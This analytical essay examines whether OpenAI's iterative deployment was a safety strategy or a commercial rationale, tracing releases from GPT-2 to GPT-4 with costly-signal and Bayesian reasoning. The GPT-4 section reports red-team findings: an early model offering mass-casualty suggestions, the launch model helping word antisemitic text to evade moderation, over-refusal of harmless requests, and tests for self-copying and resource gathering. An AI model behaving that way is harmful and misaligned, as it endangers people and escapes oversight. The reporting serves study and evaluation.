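# Was iterative deployment at OpenAI a safety strategy or a commercial rationale?

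## What is iterative deployment, and what is in dispute about it?

Iterative deployment is OpenAI's name for releasing a series of increasingly capable AI systems to users and using what it learns from each to make the next one safer. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, presents this as a safety policy. Its critics, including several former employees, reply that the policy recommends what a company with investors would want to do anyway, which is to ship products. In January, Frazier and Reslan (2026) discussed whether the strategy had always worked as intended on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare. Reslan, who works on product policy at OpenAI, argued for the strategy. Lawfare introduced the approach as "at times, controversial".

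### A nonprofit with shareholders

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab funded by donations. Its stated goal was to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", according to OpenAI's (2024) history of its structure. Its leaders came to think that better AI would take far more computing power than donors could pay for, and estimated the cost at around $10 billion. In March 2019 they set up a profit-making arm under the nonprofit's control, which OpenAI (2019) called a "capped-profit" company. Its first investors could earn up to 100 times their stake, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year, and by the 2025 restructuring it had invested more than $13 billion since 2019, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, told Fortune (2019) that the company would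 license technology to pay for its mission, but would refuse any license that conflicted with it.

On October 28, 2025, OpenAI completed a restructuring that removed the profit caps. Its for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated mission as well as returns. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the restructuring left the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, with 26% of the shares, Microsoft with roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors with the remaining 47%. The Foundation still appoints the company's directors and can remove them. A committee of the Foundation's board oversees safety across the whole business, and the committee's chair has no vote on the company's own board. Fortune (2025) reported that the new structure may give shareholders a more prominent voice in how OpenAI is run. By June 2026, the company had filed to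 sell shares to the public, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026).

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company capped returns so that it would have no incentive to chase unlimited value and "risk deploying something potentially catastrophically dangerous". If that reasoning was sound, dropping the cap in 2025 brought the incentive back. Control by the nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, remains as a counterweight, but the Foundation now owns about a quarter of the business. Its board chair, Taylor, presented this as an advantage in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), because the Foundation has more money for philanthropy when OpenAI does better as a company. *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports the Foundation's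 holdings at the end of 2025.

This means that the people who argue that releasing AI makes it safer also gain when OpenAI releases more of it, so outsiders have good reason to check the argument against what the company did. It doesn't prove that money decided any particular launch.

### The doctrine and its premise

The fullest statement of the doctrine is OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from early March 2025. (Alignment means getting an AI system to act as people intend.) OpenAI said that releasing systems step by step lets the company learn from real use about risks and misuse that laboratory tests alone would not reveal, gives society time to adapt, and lets people benefit from AI.

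Not all of these benefits are safety benefits. Learning about misuse clearly is one. Time to adapt is too, though it depends on pace. Altman's 2023 essay described giving policymakers and institutions time to understand what is happening and to put regulation in place, which they get only if releases are far enough apart. Putting AI's benefits into people's hands is the only item on the list that could serve as a sales pitch, and while it may be an excellent thing to do, it isn't a safety reason.

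All three rest on the premise that AI progresses gradually. OpenAI's goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which its charter defines as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The company wrote in 2025 that it used to picture AGI arriving in one jump. It now expects a continuous series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the one before. Under the earlier view, a lab could prepare for AGI only by treating the weak systems of the day with more caution than they needed. OpenAI gave this as its reason for holding back GPT-2, a 2019 language model that could write a few coherent paragraphs.

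The case for releasing systems assumes that AI progress is continuous. When OpenAI releases a system, users run into failures and invent abuses that its testers had not thought of, and the company builds defenses against them. Because the next system is only modestly different, most of those defenses still work on it, and any new problems are modest too. OpenAI therefore concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

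Iterative deployment depends on new models resembling earlier ones. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, thought the method works best when releases are very frequent and the changes between them are minor, and he doubted that OpenAI's systems would always differ so little (quoted in Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). OpenAI partly concedes this. In the same 2025 statement, it called lessons from earlier models or different training methods "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It also described its newest models, which reason through a problem in text before they answer, as a "new paradigm", so the caveat already applied when OpenAI published the statement.

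Harm can jump even when capability grows smoothly. A model that goes from just failing to just managing to guide an amateur through building a weapon has become only slightly more capable but far more dangerous, and "learning from real-world use" would then mean learning from an attack. Capability may not keep growing smoothly, either. Altman allowed in 2023 that an AI able to speed up its own development could bring major changes surprisingly fast. In their June 2026 plan, *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Jakub Pachocki (2026) expected AI doing AI research to set the pace of progress within a few years. If they are right, each system could be a bigger advance on the last, or systems could come so quickly that nobody has finished learning from one before the next is out.

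OpenAI did reserve the right to depart from iterative deployment. In its 2025 statement, the company said that a model's risks might one day outweigh its benefits, in which case it might test the model only in secure settings, limit it to trusted users, or release tools the AI had developed but not the AI itself. In his essay, Altman likewise promised to "significantly change" the plans for continuous deployment if the balance of good and harm shifted.

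Iterative deployment doesn't specify how long a lab should wait between releases. It differs in this from staged release, in which a lab puts out a single system in steps and studies the effects in between. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) gives GPT-2 as the example. OpenAI released it in four sizes, smallest first, over nine months, while it and outside partners did research. The waiting is part of the method in a staged release. In iterative deployment, the learning happens between one system and the next, and a lab could claim to follow the doctrine whether it launched a model every five years or every five weeks. Because the doctrine permits nearly any launch date, it can't on its own explain the dates OpenAI chose, which makes OpenAI's motive harder to judge.

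### Three claims, often treated as one

People who argue about iterative deployment tend to conflate three claims: that OpenAI's leaders really believed step-by-step release made AI safer, that this belief determined what they launched and when, and that step-by-step release does make AI safer. Any of these can be true while the others are false.

A company's motive for deploying iteratively doesn't determine whether doing so makes its models safer. Suppose OpenAI's leaders believe the continuity premise and launch accordingly, but a new model is so unlike its predecessor that the old safeguards fail and the public is harmed. Or suppose the company launches a chatbot purely to win customers, and millions of ordinary conversations expose abuses that no laboratory would have found, which it then fixes. Motives can also vary from one decision to the next. An executive who sincerely believes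 the safety argument may still bring a launch forward because a rival has one coming.

The critics Nolan quoted in 2025 were attacking different claims. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, argued that gradual rollouts may expose the public to harmful capabilities before anyone has fully dealt with them. He was disputing whether the argument is true, and his objection would hold even if everyone at OpenAI were sincere. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thought the statement felt like "marketing", which is a charge of insincerity. Trager, besides doubting the premise, had the impression that OpenAI was preparing justifications for future actions that might not meet its past safety standards. Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, also worried about future decisions, fearing a burden of proof under which the company would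 "just keep shipping" unless someone produced overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

The Decoder remarked that the new view "aligns well with their commercial strategy". It does, and that is a reason to examine the argument more closely, but the argument could still be correct.

A third reading, besides sincerity and pretext, is that OpenAI's motives were mixed, and its own account of its first product suggests this. The company wrote in 2024 that by 2020 it had to show investors its technology could earn revenue, so it built something to sell, and "in the process" found that safety in the real world differed from what it had expected in the lab. By this account, OpenAI built the product to make money, and the safety lesson was real but incidental. Altman and Pachocki wrote more frankly in 2026 that the incentives of commercial and national competition are "hard to escape".

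The claim that OpenAI had mixed motives is vague, since it covers everything from a safety policy under slight commercial pressure to a commercial policy with some safety work attached. Both motives would usually lead to the same launch, so an outsider can't tell from the launch which one decided it. The informative cases are those where the motives conflict, such as when a finished product fails a safety test or a rule would make the company lose its lead.

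### Five tests

Five questions identify such cases. In the table, the sincere reading is that OpenAI's leaders believed the safety argument and based their launch decisions on it. The commercial reading is that they launched products to earn revenue or compete, and offered the safety argument as justification.

| Test | Question | Expected on the sincere reading | Expected on the commercial reading |
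|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Did OpenAI give the reason before it had the product? | The reason comes first | The product comes first and the reason follows |
| Timing | Did launch dates follow readiness? | Dates slip when safeguards need more work | Dates track rivals' launches and the need for money |
| Constraint | Did OpenAI's rules hold when they were inconvenient? | Some reviews delay or stop a launch | Rules bend, or change, when they would block one |
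| Cost | Did OpenAI give up anything valuable? | It forgoes some revenue, users or lead | It makes only cheap sacrifices |
| Learning | Did findings change later decisions? | Past failures alter what it releases next, and how | Findings improve the product and leave launch habits alone |

Each of these tests can mislead. Passing the order test proves little, because a company that plans to sell something can write its justification years ahead. Failing it is more telling, though people sometimes discover a good reason late. Timing is hard to interpret because outsiders see the release date but seldom the deliberation behind it, and a model that comes out a week after a rival's may simply have been ready that week. Constraint gives better evidence about decisions, provided that the rule actually got in the way. If a review approves a launch everyone already wanted, the approval doesn't show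 whether the review was rigorous.

Learning from deployment has a different weakness. A purely commercial company would also fix a product that hurt its customers, so a fix alone is weak evidence of motive. It is better evidence on whether the safety argument is true, but it is still incomplete, because nobody can observe what would have happened since 2019 if OpenAI had deployed more slowly.

### Costly signals and a worked example

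The cost test rests on the economic idea of cheap talk, since a careless company can publish the same statements as a careful one. Scott Alexander made this point about Altman's 2023 essay in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*. He asked readers to imagine ExxonMobil issuing an excellent statement on climate change, with a promise to do everything environmentalists ask once the threat becomes real. Such a promise requires almost nothing of the company today because it falls due later, though an environmentalist might still be touched by it.

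A costly signal is an action that shows intent because it is burdensome enough that someone without that intent would be unlikely to take it. The economist Michael Spence worked out when such signals succeed, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in its account of the 2001 economics prize, described the central case, education as a sign of productivity. In a simple version of Spence's model, employers can't see who is productive, so they pay 2 to anyone with a diploma and 1 to anyone without. Studying costs a productive worker 0.75 and an unproductive one, who finds it harder, 1.5. The productive worker studies, because 2 minus 0.75 leaves 1.25, which is more than the 1 they would earn without a diploma. The unproductive worker doesn't, because studying would leave them with only 0.5. The diploma is informative even if the course taught nothing, because studying costs the two kinds of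 worker different amounts. If it cost both of them 0.75, both would study and employers couldn't use the diploma to tell them apart.

CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, applied the idea of costly signals to AI and distinguished four kinds. A company can tie its hands by making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break. It can spend money up front, for instance on testing facilities. It can take on continuing costs, such as checks that it must keep up for years. Or it can accept an initial cost that it may later earn back, such as the cost of building a model that is easier to interpret. Published safety rules are the first kind, and they work as a signal only if breaking them would hurt the company.

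To judge whether a sacrifice shows that OpenAI cared about safety, we can ask whether a company that cared only about revenue would have made it too. OpenAI had no commercial products when it held back GPT-2 in early 2019, so this apparently cautious delay lost it few sales, and some critics at the time thought it was a publicity stunt. Holding back a finished model that customers were waiting to pay for would be much stronger evidence of concern for safety.

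Some arithmetic makes "harder to fake" more exact. It uses the odds rule from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003):

new odds = old odds × (chance of the event on one reading ÷ chance of the event on the other)

This example uses invented numbers. A reader starts at even odds, 1 to 1, between the sincere and the commercial reading. OpenAI then publishes an essay in praise of caution. A sincere company would do that with a probability of 90%, and so would a commercial one, since the essay is good for business. The ratio is 90 ÷ 90, or 1, so the odds stay at 1 to 1 and the essay, however moving, is not evidence for either reading.

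Now suppose OpenAI keeps a finished, saleable model off the market for six months over a safety concern, and that a sincere company would do this 40% of the time and a commercial one 10% of the time. Because the delay is four times as likely from a sincere company, an observer who started at even odds would move to 4 to 1 for sincerity, a probability of 80%. A skeptic who started at 1 to 4 would move to even odds. The two still disagree, but their odds have changed by the same factor, and they can argue about the two percentages instead of each other's character. If OpenAI then skipped one of its own safety reviews to meet a launch date, and this was four times as likely from a commercial company, both would return to their starting odds.

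Multiplying ratios in this way works only for independent pieces of evidence, so a delay that OpenAI announces, explains in a blog post and mentions again in an interview should be counted once. The calculation also leaves out the possibility of mixed motives. If all three readings start out equally likely, and a company with mixed motives would hold the model back 25% of the time, then after the six-month delay the probability is about 53% for the sincere reading, 33% for the mixed one and 13% for the commercial one. The sincere reading is still four times as likely as the commercial one, but its probability is well below the 80% from the two-way calculation.

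## Did OpenAI's safety argument come before its products?

OpenAI had no commercial product until June 2020. Before then, it could not have been writing about AI release to defend a product it was selling, though it could have been preparing to sell one later.

The earliest relevant statement is the charter that OpenAI published in 2018. In it, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised that if another careful project came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. It also expected safety and security concerns to make it publish less of its research. The charter doesn't suggest that releasing systems would make later ones safer. If anything, OpenAI's safety argument then favored withholding work.

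In its charter, OpenAI said it expected to need "substantial resources" and had to build leading AI systems itself because policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient. This gave it a reason to raise money, but didn't yet favor one way of releasing a model over another.

### GPT-2, February to November 2019

*Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, February 14, 2019) announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). OpenAI declined to release the model because it feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and produce spam and abuse in bulk. It gave researchers a version less than a tenth of the size. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. It knew that other groups could rebuild the model, and hoped mainly to give the field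 time to discuss the consequences.

In its February announcement, OpenAI gave no schedule for releasing the rest and promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It introduced the term "staged release" in May, in an update to the same post, and said the purpose was to "give people time to assess the properties of these models". MIT Technology Review (2019) described this as a revision of OpenAI's stance. The plan to release GPT-2 in steps therefore came three months after the first step, but more than a year before the company had a product.

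OpenAI released a version with 355 million parameters in May and one with 774 million in August, while four research groups studied the August model and the unreleased full one. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reported researchers' finding that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had helped select the samples. OpenAI said such results made it more cautious. It still planned to release the largest model within a few months, but said that misuse of the August model or a partner's findings could change that.

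OpenAI released the largest model in November. *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported that readers had rated the new model's text only slightly more credible than the August model's, at 6.91 against 6.72 out of 10, and that OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse". Other developers had already released larger language models, so holding GPT-2 back would have offered little protection. OpenAI said it had kept to its plan anyway, to give the field a test case of a full staged release.

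One finding weighed against releasing GPT-2. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that, with some further training, the model could write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI released it anyway. In February the company had withheld the model because people might misuse it, but by November it was looking for evidence that they actually were. OpenAI made this change before it had customers, and the change is defensible because the company had nine months of observation to go on. But it moved the burden of proof toward those who wanted to wait.

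The staged release counts in OpenAI's favor on the order test, because the company gave a safety reason for releasing a model in steps when it had nothing to sell. But it took on its first investors in 2019, during the release, and a model that its makers consider too dangerous to publish attracts investors as well as journalists. Nolan reported that OpenAI let selected news outlets try a demo of the withheld model, which probably did not reassure people who suspected a publicity stunt.

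### A product with two reasons attached

On June 11, 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced an API, a paid interface that lets developers use GPT-3 on the company's servers. GPT-3 was the far more capable successor to GPT-2. The API began as a free, two-month private beta. It was OpenAI's first commercial product, as Vanian (2020) reported in *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product*. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) opened by noting that OpenAI had once withheld GPT-2 for fear of misuse and now wanted to sell the technology.

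In questions and answers attached to the announcement, OpenAI listed funding first among its reasons for selling access to the model instead of publishing it, since sales would help pay for research, safety and policy work. It added that few organizations could afford to run models this large themselves. Its safety reason was that it could cut off a customer who misused the API but couldn't recall a model that people had already downloaded, so OpenAI considered it "inherently safer" to start with a few users and add more over time.

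This argument grew out of the GPT-2 episode. OpenAI couldn't withdraw a version of GPT-2 once it had published it, so any caution had to come before the release. With the API, the company could review each customer's application before it went live and withdraw access afterward if something went wrong. That safety advantage makes an earlier release easier to justify. The API is also good for business, because it's harder to charge for a model that anyone can download. Solaiman found that developers restricted access to language models more often after GPT-2's staged release, and that the more powerful models, especially those from large companies, tended to be closed.

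The argument from learning appeared at the same time. OpenAI wrote in the announcement that it couldn't anticipate all the consequences of the technology, so it was starting with a private beta and would share what it learned. In the questions and answers, it said that seeing what went wrong in real use would guide how it deployed future systems. This is the core idea of iterative deployment, though OpenAI didn't use that name. The questions and answers were updated on September 18, 2020, so some of their wording may postdate the launch, but the announcement itself includes the promise to learn. Four days after that update, OpenAI (2020) said it had agreed to license GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products.

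The API launch is weak evidence for either the sincere or the commercial reading. A company that believed in learning from customers would mention it on launch day, but so would one that wanted a respectable reason to start selling, which puts the ratio in the odds rule close to 1.

### What two years of customers taught

In March 2022, eight OpenAI employees wrote in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* that deploying AI systems had taught them far more about safety and misuse "than would have been possible through research alone". They were the first to make this claim. OpenAI was then selling access to GPT-3 and to Codex, a model that writes computer code, and had recently ended the waiting list for its API.

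The eight had evidence for this. OpenAI had expected political propaganda to be a leading form of misuse, and because earlier propagandists had written long articles by hand, it limited how much text GPT-3 could produce at a time. A pilot study then found that the limits had little effect on violations of its rules. Meanwhile, the company had stopped hundreds of actors who were misusing GPT-3 in a much wider range of ways, including advertising dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. It hadn't foreseen some of these uses and had expected others to be rare.

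OpenAI made this claim 21 months after launching the API, but it could hardly have reported lessons from customers before it had customers. The timing is therefore poor evidence of whether the claim was an honest discovery or a convenient excuse, because either would have come after the product. The authorship is more informative. Miles Brundage and Jan Leike, who both later criticized OpenAI in public, were among the post's eight authors, so it is hard to dismiss the post as marketing.

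The authors still saw a role for waiting. They recommended that OpenAI analyze risks before launch and start with a small group of users, so that it could learn from them before launching more widely. In a footnote, they allowed that some models would benefit more than others from study before deployment.

They also discussed the commercial side openly. As part of its alignment research, OpenAI had trained a set of models called InstructGPT to follow users' intentions. Customers strongly preferred these models, so safety work had produced a better product. But the authors warned that this wouldn't always happen, because more powerful systems would often take longer to evaluate and align, "foreclosing immediate opportunities for profit".

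### Where the phrase came from

OpenAI was using the phrase "iterative deployment" by late September 2022, and possibly earlier. When it opened its image generator to anyone who signed up, OpenAI wrote in *DALL·E now available without waitlist* that expanding the system responsibly, while learning how people used and misused it, "has required an iterative deployment approach".

The phrase described how OpenAI had released one system to more and more people. In April, OpenAI had shown DALL·E 2 to a limited number of trusted users. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022), published in May, reported that the company had improved its filters with their help and would add up to 1,000 people a week. In July, OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) said the company would invite a million people over the coming weeks and sell extra credits at $15 for 115 uses. Even at May's maximum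 rate, inviting a million people would have taken about 19 years. This was still a staged release, but the stages were now groups of users instead of model sizes, and they had become much shorter.

By September, DALL·E was a paid product with competitors. VentureBeat's *OpenAI removes DALL-E beta waitlist, tests API* placed the end of the waitlist in the context of a growing number of more accessible image generators, including Midjourney, which had opened to the public in July, and Stability AI's Stable Diffusion, released as open-source software in August.

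The same week, on October 1, Altman emailed OpenAI's board about open-source strategy. The email became public in the lawsuit Musk v. Altman, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted it on his blog. Altman wanted to release a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, "before Stability or someone else does". He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded".קeeping down the number of powerful models in circulation might count as a safety benefit, but making it harder for competitors to raise money is a commercial aim. The plan would also have given up the control over misuse that OpenAI had offered as a reason for the API. Altman wasn't writing about DALL·E, so the email doesn't show why OpenAI dropped that waiting list, but it is direct evidence that he was weighing releases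 partly as moves against rivals while OpenAI was adopting the phrase.

On November 30, nine weeks after the DALL·E announcement, OpenAI launched ChatGPT and called it the latest step in its "iterative deployment of increasingly safe and useful AI systems". VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* included that sentence the same day, so it wasn't added later. The phrase now covered a series of entire systems, and the lessons from each were supposed to carry over to the next. OpenAI said that its experience with GPT-3 and Codex had informed ChatGPT's safeguards, and that training the model on people's feedback had substantially reduced harmful and untruthful answers.

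### When waiting became a risk

Three months later, OpenAI published Altman's essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which turned iterative deployment into a plan for reaching AGI. The 2022 post had focused on catching misuse of existing models. Altman now argued for deploying weaker systems to avoid "one shot to get it right" situations, in which people would have to deal with a very powerful AI without experience of weaker ones. He wrote that a gradual transition would be better than a sudden one, and that the first AGI would be "just a point along the continuum of intelligence". He promised more caution as systems came closer to AGI, and more than many users would like. He also wrote that OpenAI generally expected wider use of AI to do good and wanted to promote it, a position that fits the commercial interests of a company that charges for use.

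OpenAI's 2019 idea was different, because a staged release protects against the dangers of releasing a model by waiting. In the later version of iterative deployment, much of the protection comes from using the systems, and a long wait is dangerous because the next system will come as a bigger shock.

Suppose a lab has finished a model but doesn't know whether scammers will find it useful. Under the 2019 approach, it would publish a weaker version, ask researchers to study the question, and hold back the full model until they had an answer. That answer might be a reason not to release the full model. Under the later argument, the same uncertainty gives the lab a safety reason to launch now, because it will find out by launching.

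The two ideas are compatible, and the 2022 post combined them when it recommended starting small and learning from use. But the later idea depends on the continuity premise, while a staged release works as long as researchers can spot some of the dangers during the pauses.

### OpenAI's 2025 account of GPT-2

In its March 2025 statement, OpenAI attributed its caution over GPT-2 to its former belief that AGI would arrive in a sudden jump, and called that caution "outsized" relative to the model's apparent power.

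Brundage, an author of the 2019 GPT-2 announcement, publicly objected that same week, TechCrunch reported in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead criticizes the company for ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. According to Nolan, he praised most of the statement but thought it rewrote the history of GPT-2 "in a concerning way".

His main objection was that OpenAI had contrasted the GPT-2 release with iterative deployment, when the release was an early example of it. He wrote that the release was "100% consistent" with OpenAI's current philosophy and had foreshadowed it, because OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared what it learned at each step. He said that none of this approach had depended on thinking of AGI as discontinuous.

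Brundage also defended the caution itself, writing that many security experts had thanked OpenAI for it at the time. According to The Decoder's summary, he argued that the approach was careful given the information then available.

He worried most that OpenAI might use this history to demand overwhelming evidence of danger before delaying a launch. He called this "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems". He added that if he still worked at OpenAI, he would ask why the company had written the post this way and what it hoped to achieve by disparaging caution so one-sidedly.

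The record from 2019 mostly supports Brundage on the history. OpenAI's GPT-2 announcements that year were about fake news, spam, propaganda and how hard it is to detect machine-written text, and none of them mentions a sudden arrival of AGI. Even the 2018 charter fits poorly with the 2025 account, because OpenAI wrote in the charter that AI would have "broad societal impact before AGI".

OpenAI had also given a different account a year earlier. In a comment to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, OpenAI (2024) began its history of releasing AI models with GPT-2. It said it had been unsure whether people could use the model for things like phishing, had tried a staged release, and had published the full model once it saw no significant misuse. It also said it had seen the benefits of iterative deployment "over and over again", both when it launched products and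 when it published models for download.

Brundage's account is also slightly too simple. When OpenAI announced in February 2019 that it was withholding GPT-2, it didn't mention any later incremental releases. OpenAI is right that it treated GPT-2 partly as a rehearsal. It called the decision an experiment in publication norms that the field would eventually need, and it hoped the full staged release would help "developers of future powerful models". So some of its caution was about systems more powerful than GPT-2. But a lab that expects AI to improve gradually also has reason to rehearse, so the rehearsal isn't evidence that OpenAI expected a sudden jump.

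In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz defended OpenAI's decision to release GPT-2 in stages. Critics in 2019 had wanted OpenAI to publish the full model at once, when nobody knew what it would do. It turned out to do little, but he argued that the point of iterative deployment is to find out what a system does while you can still turn it off. OpenAI couldn't turn off the smaller versions once people had downloaded them, but it could and did hold back the larger ones.

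The fact that GPT-2 did no visible damage can't settle whether OpenAI was too careful. Suppose OpenAI had put the chance of serious misuse at one in ten. Nine times out of ten, nothing would have happened and people would have called the delay silly. Delaying would still have been the right choice if the possible harm was more than ten times as bad as waiting nine months. Jack Clark, who co-wrote the 2019 announcement, became more wary of acting on predictions like these. In remarks that Willison quoted, he warned that people who foresee a risk can be wrong about its scale and severity, and that this is a big problem when they use imagined risks to justify policy in the present. He was talking about government regulation, though, which is much harder to reverse than a company's decision to wait a few months.

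Brundage's fear about the burden of proof is harder to check, because it concerns what OpenAI might do later. If the company had required overwhelming evidence of danger before delaying a release in February 2019, it would have had to publish GPT-2 immediately, since most of the evidence came from research that the delay made possible. OpenAI didn't adopt that rule in the 2025 statement, and it also wrote there that "the best time to act is before risks fully materialize", which is close to Brundage's view. He presented his complaint as one about the impression the GPT-2 passage gave.

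### Two versions of the same page

OpenAI appears to have changed the passage about GPT-2 soon after publishing it. In the version Mowshowitz quoted, OpenAI wrote that expecting a sudden jump leads a lab to treat current systems with "a level of caution disproportionate to their apparent power". The current page has "safety lessons come from" treating them with "outsized caution". His version also has "didn't release the model", where the current page has "initially didn't release the model". Nolan quoted the newer wording about caution on March 7, 2025, so if OpenAI did edit the page, it probably did so within days.

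The two versions also differ in a sentence about social disruption that is unrelated to GPT-2. This makes it more likely that the text was edited than that Mowshowitz miscopied one paragraph.

The newer wording is more accurate, since OpenAI eventually released GPT-2. It's also a little more favorable to the 2019 decision, because it presents the caution as something a lab can learn from. But OpenAI still attributes the caution to a belief in sudden progress, which is the claim Brundage disputed.

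A year later, Altman (2026) wrote in *Our principles* that the worry about GPT-2 was "misplaced" in retrospect, but that it "led to us discovering the strategy of iterative deployment". He agreed with Brundage that the strategy grew out of the GPT-2 release, but still said the worry was mistaken.

### How much of the argument came after the fact?

The table sets OpenAI's safety reasons beside its commercial interests and what it was selling at the time.

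| Date | Safety reason | Commercial interest | On sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, charter | Avoid a race; publish less research | Need for substantial resources | Nothing |
| 2019, GPT-2 | Time to study each size before releasing the next | None stated; publicity and new investors | Nothing |
| 2020, API | Control over misuse; learning from customers | Funding | API access to GPT-3, free at first |
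| March 2022, misuse lessons | Deployment taught more than research alone | Customers prefer better-aligned models | API access to GPT-3 and Codex |
| Late 2022, DALL·E and ChatGPT | Learning from each group of users, then from each system | Paying users; rival image generators | API access and DALL·E credits |
| February 2023, *Planning for AGI and beyond* | Avoid having one shot at AGI | Wider use of AI | API access, DALL·E credits and ChatGPT Plus subscriptions |

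Parts of OpenAI's safety argument came before its products, so the charge that it made up the whole argument after the fact is wrong. The company gave safety reasons for limiting a release 16 months before it had a product, and three months later it had a plan for releasing GPT-2 in steps. The idea of learning from customers arrived with the first product, so the order of events doesn't show whether that idea was a motive or an excuse.

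OpenAI didn't set out its stronger argument, that deployment is itself a way to make AGI safe, until February 2023, when it had been running a commercial API for more than two and a half years and ChatGPT was already public. Its staff may have believed the argument before OpenAI published it. They may also have come to it sincerely through experience, and the 2022 post on misuse is good evidence that some of them did. But OpenAI can't cite it as the original reason for its first product, because in 2020 it gave more modest reasons. It said that it needed the money and that an API would be safer than a downloadable model.

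## Why did OpenAI release ChatGPT and GPT-4 when it did?

OpenAI had finished GPT-4 by August 2022. Its leaders thought the model would change the world, but they held it back for about seven months, until March 14, 2023. In the meantime, on November 30, 2022, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, a chatbot that ran on the older GPT-3.5, so quietly that some of its own safety staff didn't notice. The same leaders made both decisions, which support opposite answers to whether iterative deployment was a safety strategy.

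### What OpenAI did with GPT-4 first

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes a system card, which describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI started recruiting outside experts to attack GPT-4 in August 2022, and more than 50 took part, from fields including chemistry, nuclear risk and cybersecurity. When a tester asked how to kill the most people with one dollar, an early version offered suggestions. Experts who looked into weapons found that GPT-4 sometimes saved them several hours of research compared with a search engine, although many of its answers were too vague to use.

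OpenAI then retrained the model. Human trainers wrote sample answers and ranked the model's outputs, a second model learned to predict those rankings, and OpenAI rewarded GPT-4 for answers that the second model rated highly. This made GPT-4 safer, but it was still easy to lead into mistakes and too quick to refuse harmless requests. So OpenAI had a copy of GPT-4 grade the answers against a written rubric that distinguished proper refusals from evasive ones and harmless answers from forbidden ones. OpenAI then rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and for answering requests that the company knew were safe.

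By OpenAI's measurements, the retrained model was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to comply with requests for forbidden content. On a standard test, it produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. But the launch version still complied when a tester asked it to word an antisemitic statement so that Twitter wouldn't take it down.

The outside testing was also incomplete. OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, early access to test whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help. The center found the versions it tried ineffective at this. But it never had the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems, and it couldn't train the model further for the task. OpenAI wrote that the center would need to test the final version and train it for the task before anyone could judge the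 risk reliably, but released the model without waiting for those tests. OpenAI ran its own adversarial tests on the launch version on March 10, four days before the release, though it had tested similar versions earlier.

Even with these gaps, the preparation is good evidence of sincerity. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, from September 2026, Brockman recalled that it was obvious from the first conversation with GPT-4 that the model would change the world. He called the wait a "six-month delay". It closely resembles the hypothetical case of a company that keeps a finished, saleable model off the market for half a year.

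The delay is weaker evidence of a safety motive than that case. A company that cared only about revenue would also hesitate to sell a model that gives advice on mass murder, so it would have done some of this safety work anyway. OpenAI also ran short of computing power. According to Forbes' *THE AI ERA BEGINS RIGHT NOW* (2023), ChatGPT's popularity so overwhelmed the company that it moved some of the load onto its training supercomputer, while work on future models such as GPT-4 "took a back seat". Safety may therefore explain only part of the delay.

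Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company sincerely motivated by safety would have waited this long 60% of the time, and a commercially motivated one 30% of the time. The delay would then double the odds that OpenAI was sincere, and a reader who started at even odds would end at about 67%. That is a meaningful shift, but it would be larger if the model had been ready for customers in August.

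### Why release a chatbot in the meantime?

OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a free research preview meant to gather feedback. In his announcement, which Willison quoted three years later, Altman called it "an early demo" and "very much a research release".

OpenAI collected answers that ChatGPT's users had flagged as false and used them in training GPT-4. In the company's internal tests, GPT-4 then scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding made-up claims about the world. This is how iterative deployment is supposed to work. OpenAI released a weaker system and within four months had used what it learned to improve a stronger one. The improvement is weaker evidence that OpenAI's motive was safety, since a chatbot that invents fewer facts is also easier to sell.

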